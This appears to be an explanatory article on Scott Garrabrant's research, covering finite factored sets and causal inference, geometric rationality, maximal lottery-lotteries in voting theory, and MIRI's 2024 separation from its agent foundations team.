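A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole. Each partition corresponds to a question about an element of the set, with one part for each answer. A factorization is a collection of such questions, each with at least two answers, in which every combination of answers fits exactly one element. On a chessboard, "which row?" and "which column?" form a factorization of the 64 squares. Garrabrant calls the questions factors, and calls a set together with a factorization a factored set.

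Take the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first bit and Y the second, and let Z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The values of any two of these variables determine the pair, so {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z} are all factorizations. The only other one is the trivial factorization, whose single factor distinguishes all four pairs. A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, but a set of six has 61, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹.

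The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If we think of the factors as independent sources of randomness, the history lists the sources the variable depends on. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One variable is before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before if the other's history contains additional factors. If the factors are revealed one at a time, in any order, the earlier variable is never settled after the later one.

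If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is {X}, the history of Z is {Z}, and the history of Y is {X, Z}. So X and Z are orthogonal, and both come strictly before Y. If the factors are X and Y, then X and Y are orthogonal, and Z comes after both. Ordering the variables therefore requires finding out which factors produced the data.

### Inferring which bit came first

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known method for inferring causes from statistics. He draws variables as points and causes as arrows between them, with no loops, and uses patterns of independence in the data to work out which way the arrows point. The method starts from a list of variables chosen in advance, whereas Garrabrant wanted to start from only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

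Suppose someone sends a bit X over a noisy line. X is 1 with probability 0.3, and the noise flips it with probability 0.1, whatever its value. Y is the bit that arrives. An analyst knows how often each pair of values occurs, but not which of the two bits was sent.

| X | Y | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.27 |

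Pearl's method cannot determine the causal direction from X and Y alone, because the two are dependent and an arrow from X to Y fits the table as well as an arrow from Y to X.

Garrabrant's method uses every variable that can be defined on the four outcomes, including Z, which is 1 when the bits differ. The bits differ 10% of the time when X is 0 (0.07 out of 0.70) and 10% when X is 1 (0.03 out of 0.30), so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are dependent, because the bits differ about 21% of the time when Y is 1 and about 5% when Y is 0.

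Now consider any factored set that might have produced the data, including one with hidden factors, and assume that X and Z are orthogonal in it. Write h(X) for the history of X. The argument has three steps:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). None is in h(Z), because X and Z are orthogonal. So all of h(X) is in h(Y).
2. By the same argument with X and Z exchanged, all of h(Z) is in h(Y).
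3. Z varies, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

Garrabrant proves this from the independence facts alone, and the probabilities above are just one case that fits them.

The argument works only if the independence of X and Z comes from the way the data arose, not from a numerical coincidence. Exactly the same table could arise if Y came first and noise then turned it into X, but the noise would have to flip a 1 with probability 7/34 and a 0 with probability 1/22. A slight change to either number alone would make X and Z dependent. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

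The example makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. An analyst who thought of adding Z as a third variable could use Pearl's rules to draw arrows from X and Z to Y. The advantage of factored sets is that nobody has to think of Z. Pearl's method cannot simply include every definable variable, because many are exact functions of one another, and it handles such variables poorly.

### The fundamental theorem

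What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets justifies inferring orthogonality from independence in the data. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a more careful definition of history. Suppose the factors are two coin tosses, and we learn that the coins match. We can now infer the second coin's result from the first, so the two are no longer separate sources of randomness. The history of a variable given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and whose possible values within the event do not depend on the factors outside the set. Given that the coins match, the history of the first coin contains both coins.

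Two variables A and B are orthogonal given C if, for every value c of C, their histories given c share no factor. The theorem says that this happens exactly when

P(a, c) · P(b, c) = P(a, b, c) · P(c)

for all values a, b and c, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, written without division.

The proof turns probabilities into polynomials by giving each answer to each factor its own algebraic symbol. In the noisy line, p₀ and p₁ stand for X = 0 and X = 1, and q₀ and q₁ stand for Z = 0 and Z = 1. Each outcome becomes a product of symbols, and each event becomes a sum of these products. The event Y = 1 contains the (X, Y) pairs 01, where Z = 1, and 11, where Z = 0, so its polynomial is p₀q₁ + p₁q₀. Substituting the probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, the probability that Y is 1.

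Q(c) denotes the polynomial of the event c. If A and B share no factor given c, each polynomial in the equation splits into one piece involving only A's factors and another involving only the remaining factors. The two sides then contain the same four pieces, so they are equal in every distribution.

The other direction is harder. If the equation holds in every distribution, then Q(a, c) · Q(b, c) and Q(a, b, c) · Q(c) agree for all positive inputs, so they are the same polynomial, and Q(c) divides Q(a, c) · Q(b, c). Polynomials break down uniquely into irreducible ones, as whole numbers break down into primes, and the irreducible pieces of Q(c) each involve a separate group of factors. Suppose A and B share a factor given c, and let r be the irreducible piece of Q(c) that involves it. Since r divides every product Q(a, c) · Q(b, c), it must divide Q(a, c) for every a, or Q(b, c) for every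 b. If it divides Q(a, c) for every a, the factors in r make no difference to A given c, so the shared factor is not in A's history, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to B.

### Infinite sets

Garrabrant's theorem covers only finite sets, and he did not expect it to hold for all infinite ones. For infinitely many independent coins, each with its own bias, let A be the event that every coin lands heads and B the event that every coin lands tails. Both events depend on all the coins, so they should not count as orthogonal. But no choice of biases gives both events a positive probability, so they are independent in every distribution.

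One of Garrabrant's later co-authors, Matthias Mayer, found a version of the theorem for arbitrary collections of independent variables, including infinite collections and continuous variables. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, starts with a reference distribution and considers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. The two coin events no longer contradict the theorem, because at least one of them has probability zero under all of these distributions, and Mayer's definition ignores differences of probability zero. Each exact value of a continuous variable also has probability zero, so one cannot condition on the values one at a time. Mayer deals with this by letting the history vary at random with the outcome.

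### Averages and causal graphs

In December 2024, Garrabrant and five co-authors, including Mayer, restated the theory for researchers who work with causal graphs. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces partitions with ordinary random variables, calls orthogonality "structural independence", and shows that the theory covers cases that graphs cannot.

The main example is an average. Let X be a list of measurements, let Y be their mean, and let Z be Y plus some independent noise. Once we know the mean, the individual measurements don't help us predict Z any better. The mean adds nothing if we already know the measurements, because we can compute it from them. But X and Y together do help us predict Z. Under the rules for reading independence off a causal graph, if X is irrelevant to Z given Y, and Y is irrelevant to Z given X, then the pair must be irrelevant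 to Z. So no causal graph represents all three facts faithfully. The same problem arises whenever a model includes both fine details and a summary of them, such as the energies of gas particles and the temperature of the gas.

Factored spaces allow the combination, and they can also represent causal graphs. To convert a graph, Garrabrant and colleagues give each variable one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. If the graph is a single arrow from one bit to another, the factors are the first bit, the value the second bit would take if the first were 0, and the value it would take if the first were 1. They prove that independence in the graph matches structural independence in the factored space, and that one variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly earlier in the factored space.

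They also strengthen the fundamental theorem by showing that, to be structural, an independence only has to survive all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities, rather than hold in every distribution. This defines precisely when an independence is not a numerical accident, although data from a single fixed distribution cannot show whether the condition holds.

Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already published a method in 2017 that looks for independence between functions of variables, but it applied only to two binary variables. Another line of research builds a separate causal graph for each level of description and maps one graph onto another, and researchers have already used it to interpret neural networks. Garrabrant and colleagues hope for similar uses, but their paper offers theorems and examples, with no test on data.

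### What the theory still lacks

Inference is a practical obstacle to using factored sets. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide, from a list of which variables are orthogonal, whether one variable must come before another. Checking every factored set up to some size would require a bound on how large the relevant ones could be, which he did not have. He also had no efficient method for the cases that can be decided.

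Equal probabilities are also a problem. If all four pairs of bits are equally likely, then X, Y and Z are pairwise independent. They cannot all be orthogonal, because any two determine the third, and every history would then be empty. At least one of the independences must be accidental, and the data do not show which. Garrabrant had hoped to use a logical inductor's probabilities to infer which mathematical facts depend on which others. He expected this pattern to be common there and did not know how to handle it.

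Pearl's graphs can also be used to predict the effects of interventions, which force a variable to take a value. Factored sets have only a partial counterpart, which is to take a world and replace the values of some factors with their values in another world. This gives a definite answer only when the variable to be changed determines the values of all the factors in its history. In the noisy line, with X and Z as the factors, Y doesn't determine both. Starting from 00, one could make Y equal 1 by changing the noise, which gives 01, or by changing the bit that was sent, which gives 11. A graph with an arrow from X to Y gives 01, because forcing Y leaves X unchanged.

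### Applications to agents

Garrabrant was originally interested in agents that reason about the effects of their own choices. A Go player picks a move by predicting what will follow, so what follows seems to come both before and after the move. Causal graphs do not allow such loops. In a factored set, a coarse description of something is never later than a detailed description of the same thing, because the coarse description's history contains no factors that are missing from the detailed one's. The player's rough forecast can therefore come before the move, while the detailed course of the game comes after it.

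In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) objected that forecasts can be wrong, and that a wrong forecast is not just a coarse version of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that exact relationships can still be useful in a simplified model. For example, two calculators may not always agree, but a high-level model can assume that they do. He was not sure that this was his real disagreement with Pearl. He thought the real disagreement might be over his view that variables have no reality beyond the information they carry. If X and X′ are exact copies, he sees no sense in asking which of them Y depends on, whereas a causal graph must have an arrow from one or the other.

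He also used factored sets to redefine observation. An agent observes a fact if its choice has no effect on whether the fact is true, and if, whenever the fact is false, its choice has no effect on anything it cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the fact is true. By this definition, Alice in the poker game has not observed that her card is Low, even though she has looked at it, because a policy of showing Low cards raises her loss if the card is High. This fits the updateless advice to keep the card hidden. The definition covers when an agent can safely ignore the other possibilities, but not how it should choose when it can't. Garrabrant called these applications speculative and thought it very likely that some would prove to be dead ends.

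## Geometric rationality and the end of MIRI's team, 2022 to 2026

In his earlier work, Garrabrant questioned assumptions about what an agent can compute and where its boundaries lie, but mostly did not question the rule that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. He challenged that rule in *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of eight posts from November and December 2022. The series brings together methods from gambling, bargaining and learning that multiply where the standard rule adds. He wrote most of it in about a week in November, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. Garrabrant thought that members of this movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, suddenly needed these ideas.

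Where an ordinary expectation adds up probability-weighted values, the geometric expectation, which Garrabrant defines in *The Geometric Expectation*, raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G[X] = x₁^(p₁) × x₂^(p₂) × … = exp(E[log X])

If a fair coin decides whether someone has $1 or $100, the ordinary expectation is $50.50 and the geometric expectation is √(1 × 100) = $10. Maximizing the geometric expectation is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm, which is how textbooks usually present these methods.

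The geometric expectation requires values that are not negative, and it depends on where zero is set. A reader of the post asked about a coin toss that pays either 1 cent or $100. The geometric expectation of the payout is $1, which is far too low for such a bet. But if someone already has $1,000, the geometric expectation of her total wealth is √(1,000.01 × 1,100), or about $1,049, so the bet is worth about $49 to her. With money, the natural zero is having none. Most other things people care about have no obvious zero, and this problem comes up throughout the series.

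### Betting as a coalition of possible selves

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that she knows lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads, each toss multiplies her wealth by 1 + f with probability 0.6 and by 1 − f with probability 0.4. The ordinary expectation, 1 + 0.2f, is highest when she stakes everything. The geometric expectation is

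(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

It is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. This is Kelly betting, and with a 20% stake her wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run.

If she starts with $100 and stakes everything on each of ten tosses, her expected wealth at the end is $619. But that average comes from a 0.6% chance of $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of nothing, and if she keeps going she is almost sure to be ruined. If she instead staked 20% of her current wealth on each toss, six heads and four tails would leave her with about $122.

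The usual argument for Kelly betting is about the long run, but Garrabrant's applies even to a single bet. He imagines two future selves of the gambler, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and gives each a share of the gambler's $100 equal to its probability. The heads self bets her $60 on heads and the tails self bets her $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads. If the gambler instead bet all $100 on heads, she would be taking $40 from the tails self because the heads self was more likely.

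The same holds for groups. Suppose a friend with $100 gives tails a 90% chance and so stakes $80 on it. A third person has $200 and thinks the gambler and the friend are equally likely to be right. Her probability of tails is 65%, so she stakes $60 on tails, which equals the net bet of the other two. If the coin lands heads, the gambler has $120 and the friend has $20. By Bayes' rule, the third person now trusts the gambler six times as much as the friend, matching the ratio of their wealth. On the next toss she stakes $8 on heads, which again equals the others' net bet. So the movement of money between Kelly bettors reproduces Bayesian updating. If everyone instead staked everything on the likelier side, the gambler's and friend's bets would cancel out, while the third person would put $200 on tails.

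The match is exact only if the odds are fair on both sides. If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, the two selves' separate bets leave $117 after heads and $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads leaves the same $117 after heads but $82.11 after tails. Garrabrant treats the choice among such improvements as a bargain between the selves, and the $17.89 bet is the one that maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth.

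### Learning by giving every hypothesis a turn

Thompson sampling is a way to learn which actions work. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and takes the action that would be best if it were true. *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* derives this method from the geometric expectation. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of 70% favour going left and the rest favour going right. If the learner goes left with probability q, the geometric expectation of its chance of taking the best action is q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3, which is highest at q = 0.7.

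Thompson sampling makes a learner explore enough. Suppose one hypothesis is right about everything except that it predicts wolves behind a certain door. If it starts with enough probability, a learner who maximizes expected reward never opens the door and never finds out that the hypothesis is wrong. If she explores at a fixed rate, like Garrabrant's earlier logical inductor agents, she never stops making mistakes. If the rate instead falls, say to 1/n on day n, and the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of 2, she may never explore on one of those days. A Thompson sampler opens the door with the probability she assigns to hypotheses under which opening it is best, and bad hypotheses lose probability when their predictions fail. If the true hypothesis has a positive probability at the start, her chance of taking the best action tends to 1. But the best action here is the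 one that is best for the current day's reward, so the result doesn't protect her from a mistake she cannot undo.

A commenter raised a different objection, using the example of a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. A sensible person passes, but a Thompson sampler keeps guessing, because under each hypothesis about the combination, the best action is to guess that combination. The commenter noted that a simple majority vote among hypotheses would fail in the same way, because it too uses only the best action under each hypothesis. Garrabrant agreed that the hypotheses could bargain over points instead, in which case the learner would pass. The result would then depend on where zero is set, a choice Thompson sampling avoids by turning everything into probabilities.

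### Nash bargaining

In Nash bargaining, each person has a zero point, usually what she gets if there is no agreement. The group picks the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their zero points. This is the same as maximizing the geometric expectation of each person's ordinary expected utility, taken over who one might turn out to be.

Suppose Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston, and each values the preferred city at 1 and the other at 0. If they choose Atlanta with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is p(1 − p). The Nash solution maximizes this product, so it is a fair coin toss. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 doesn't change his preferences, because a utility function represents the same preferences on any scale. But a utilitarian, who maximizes the sum, now always chooses Boston. An egalitarian,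 who maximizes the expected utility of whoever is worse off, chooses Atlanta with probability 10/11, because a small chance of Boston is enough to give Bob the same expected utility as Alice. The Nash solution is still a fair coin toss, because every product is 10 times larger.

Garrabrant uses this to reconcile the two views. He rescales everyone's utility so that each person gets exactly 1 from the Nash solution. If some other option had a weighted average utility of 1 + ε, mixing in a small probability of that option would raise the average logarithm at a rate of ε. The Nash solution already maximizes the average logarithm, so no such option exists. The Nash solution is therefore also a utilitarian optimum on this scale. It is an egalitarian optimum too, because any option that gave everyone more than 1 would raise the average above 1.

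The argument needs a zero point and a weight for each person. Garrabrant thought these were easier to settle than the scale of each person's utility, but he had no general method for settling either. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 post by another writer, shows how hard the zero point can be to set in larger groups. If three people fail to agree, two may still work together, so the third person's fallback depends on which factions form.

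The parts of a single person can also bargain. *Respecting Your Local Preferences* describes someone who is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third in favour of playing a video game. Under majority rule she would never play. If each part values time equally and has a zero point of getting no time, the weighted Nash solution gives a third of her time to the game.

Garrabrant takes ordinary averages within a person or a hypothesis and geometric averages between them. If these units are too large, a majority inside one can take everything. If they are too small, the agent spreads its effort so widely that it hardly maximizes anything. He thinks the right boundary depends on context and gives no rule for drawing it.

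### Giving up the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) acts as if maximizing expected utility. Independence requires that someone who prefers B to A also prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, because the lottery's value is an average of theirs. As a couple, Alice and Bob prefer a coin toss to either city, so they violate the axioms.

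Kelly betting does not violate them, because it maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. The conflict arises only when an ordinary average for each person is followed by a geometric average over people.

Garrabrant's main example adds a third option, California, where Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer. Bob would much prefer California to either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. Giving California a utility of 2 for Alice and 10 for Bob fits the story.

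| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

They pick Boston when Boston and Atlanta are the only options. Once California is also possible, they make Atlanta their fallback, because Bob already does well in most possible futures.

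The standard objection is that a bookmaker can exploit them. They start with Boston as the fallback and pay a penny to change it to Atlanta. If the offer falls through, only Atlanta and Boston are left, so they pay another penny to change back. Similarly, a couple who prefer a coin toss to either city would want to toss again as soon as the coin landed.

Garrabrant replies that the couple are updateless, like the poker player who keeps her Low card hidden. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair across all the possible futures, and they keep to it after learning which future they are in, so they turn down the second trade. This answers the bookmaker, but it makes the couple's choice depend on possibilities that are already gone. "Unpacking Geometric Rationality" points out that discovering a new option can also reverse a preference between two old ones. If the offer arrives and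 disappears before Alice and Bob have discussed a fallback, Garrabrant suggests they can follow the plan they would have made, but they then have to work out what that plan would have been.

One commenter argued that the example doesn't concern rational preference. Bob still wants to live in Boston, and his promise to Alice only gives him more to lose by insisting. The commenter thought the couple would do better with an insurance contract in which Bob moves to Boston and compensates Alice. Garrabrant answered that the preference he was describing belongs to the couple, and asked why Bob can have preferences if a couple can't. He agreed that if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities, but said he had chosen a decision too large for such compensation.

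The commenter also cited John Harsanyi's 1950s theorem that a group can be rational and respect its members' unanimous preferences only by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. But Harsanyi's definition of a rational group includes independence, so the theorem cannot settle whether rationality requires independence. Another commenter proposed keeping the axiom and describing outcomes in more detail, so that "Atlanta after a lost chance at California" has its own utility. This is always possible, but it makes the axiom much less restrictive.

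Wei Dai has said that he arrived at updateless decision theory partly by asking what follows if the independence axiom fails. A later post, *On The Independence Axiom*, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually dropped to obtain new geometries.

### Concave values

Expected utility is a linear function of lotteries, so the value of a fair coin toss between two lotteries is the average of their values. A concave function can value the toss above that average but never below it, so an agent can prefer the toss to either lottery. Garrabrant wanted to use concave functions as a weaker replacement for utility functions. He noticed that Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Diffractor were also using them in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not fully describe the world. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability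 distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. The resulting value function is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions.

A geometric average of non-negative concave functions is concave. Rescaling one of the functions only rescales the average, so the functions don't need a common unit. Garrabrant called this "a bit of a miracle", since an ordinary average of utility functions depends on their relative scales.

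Garrabrant did not find an equivalent of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In *Concave Utility Question*, he asked whether a weaker set of axioms implies that an agent's preferences come from a concave function. AlexMennen, another LessWrong user, showed that the answer to the original question was no, and a version that did not require the function to be continuous also failed. At the end of the series, Garrabrant wrote that he did not "have the math" and was offering a reaction to a flawed theory rather than a theory of his own. He also suggested that evolution had inclined people towards geometric rationality, but said this was an empirical question and he had not studied the data.

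### Lotteries over lotteries

In the same period, Garrabrant worked on voting, where lotteries can also resolve conflicts. Suppose voters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, B to C by 60% to 40%, and C to A by 55% to 45%. Whoever wins, a majority would rather have someone else. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a chance of winning such that, if its pick is compared with any other lottery's pick, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the maximal lottery's pick as to prefer the other pick. Here it gives A and C a 40% chance each and B a 20% chance. If a majority prefers one candidate to every rival, the maximal lottery always picks that candidate.

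Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn did so independently in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that they are the only voting rule that satisfies two conditions: if two electorates separately reach the same result, they must also reach it when they vote together, and adding near-copies of a candidate must not change the result for the others. No rule without a random element satisfies both. The proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) say this makes the proof more elegant but complicates comparison with other results.

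Maximal lotteries use only voters' rankings, which can lead to bad outcomes. Suppose three voters each want a different leader. Each values her favourite at 1, having no leader at 0.1, and the other two candidates at 0. For each candidate, two of the three voters would prefer no leader, so the maximal lottery always chooses no leader. Yet every voter would rather pick one of the three candidates at random, which is worth ⅓ to each of them.

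Garrabrant's remedy is to let every lottery over candidates run as a candidate. A lottery-lottery is a lottery over these lotteries, so one lottery is drawn first and the winner is then drawn from it. Comparing two lottery-lotteries means drawing one lottery from each and asking a random voter which gives her the higher expected utility. A maximal lottery-lottery is one that no other beats. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant conjectured that one always exists.

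He proved this for the case where there are only finitely many lotteries to choose from. In the proof, Alice and Bob each pick a lottery, and Alice's score is the share of voters who prefer hers minus the share who prefer Bob's. This game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of possibly random strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Since the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, Alice's equilibrium strategy scores at least zero on average against anything Bob does, which makes it a maximal lottery-lottery.

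With infinitely many options, there may be no equilibrium. For example, a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins has none. A standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium in infinite games like Garrabrant's if scores change continuously, but scores in his game can jump, because a tiny change in a lottery can reverse a voter's narrow preference. He and Sam Eisenstat searched the literature on auctions, which have similar jumps, and found nothing that worked. A commenter proposed a proof based on a learning algorithm, then withdrew it because its final step took a limit that might not exist.

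In practice, an election could allow only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. In an example with three candidates and three voters, Garrabrant computed probabilities of 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 for the candidates with one value of n, and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 with another. This is slight evidence that the results converge. The pattern of lotteries in the solution was intricate, and he guessed it was a fractal.

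lorxus later announced an existence proof in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*. The proof compares lottery-lotteries by the geometric average of the voters' expected utilities, which changes continuously, so the standard theorem applies. Garrabrant objected that this replaces his concept with the Nash bargaining solution, which was already known to exist. He had meant maximal lottery-lotteries to be the best version of majority rule, but under Nash bargaining, most voters' favourite candidate can still lose. lorxus conceded that the post "sure doesn't prove that they exist" in Garrabrant's sense, and a note on the sequel acknowledges the difference. No proof or counterexample for the original conjecture appears to have been published by late 2026.

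### MIRI parts with the team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but had its own restricted funding. They decided a separation made the most sense. By then, MIRI was concentrating on persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development.

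One reader objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least formally host research on problems that must be solved before AI development resumes. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders were not hopeful enough about the field to keep supporting it. MIRI could hold this view and still want a pause if it thought other research would make better use of the time. Another reader, who had drafted an open letter against the decision, changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organization that doubted their work.

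A new organization called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. In August 2024, Garrabrant's co-author Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding. He planned to keep studying when an agent can trust its successors, and to work more openly, because secrecy at MIRI had worn him down and, he thought, slowed the research.

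Garrabrant's main publication since leaving is the December 2024 paper on factored space models. He published the geometric rationality series on LessWrong, where the latest post listed on his profile is his question about concave functions.
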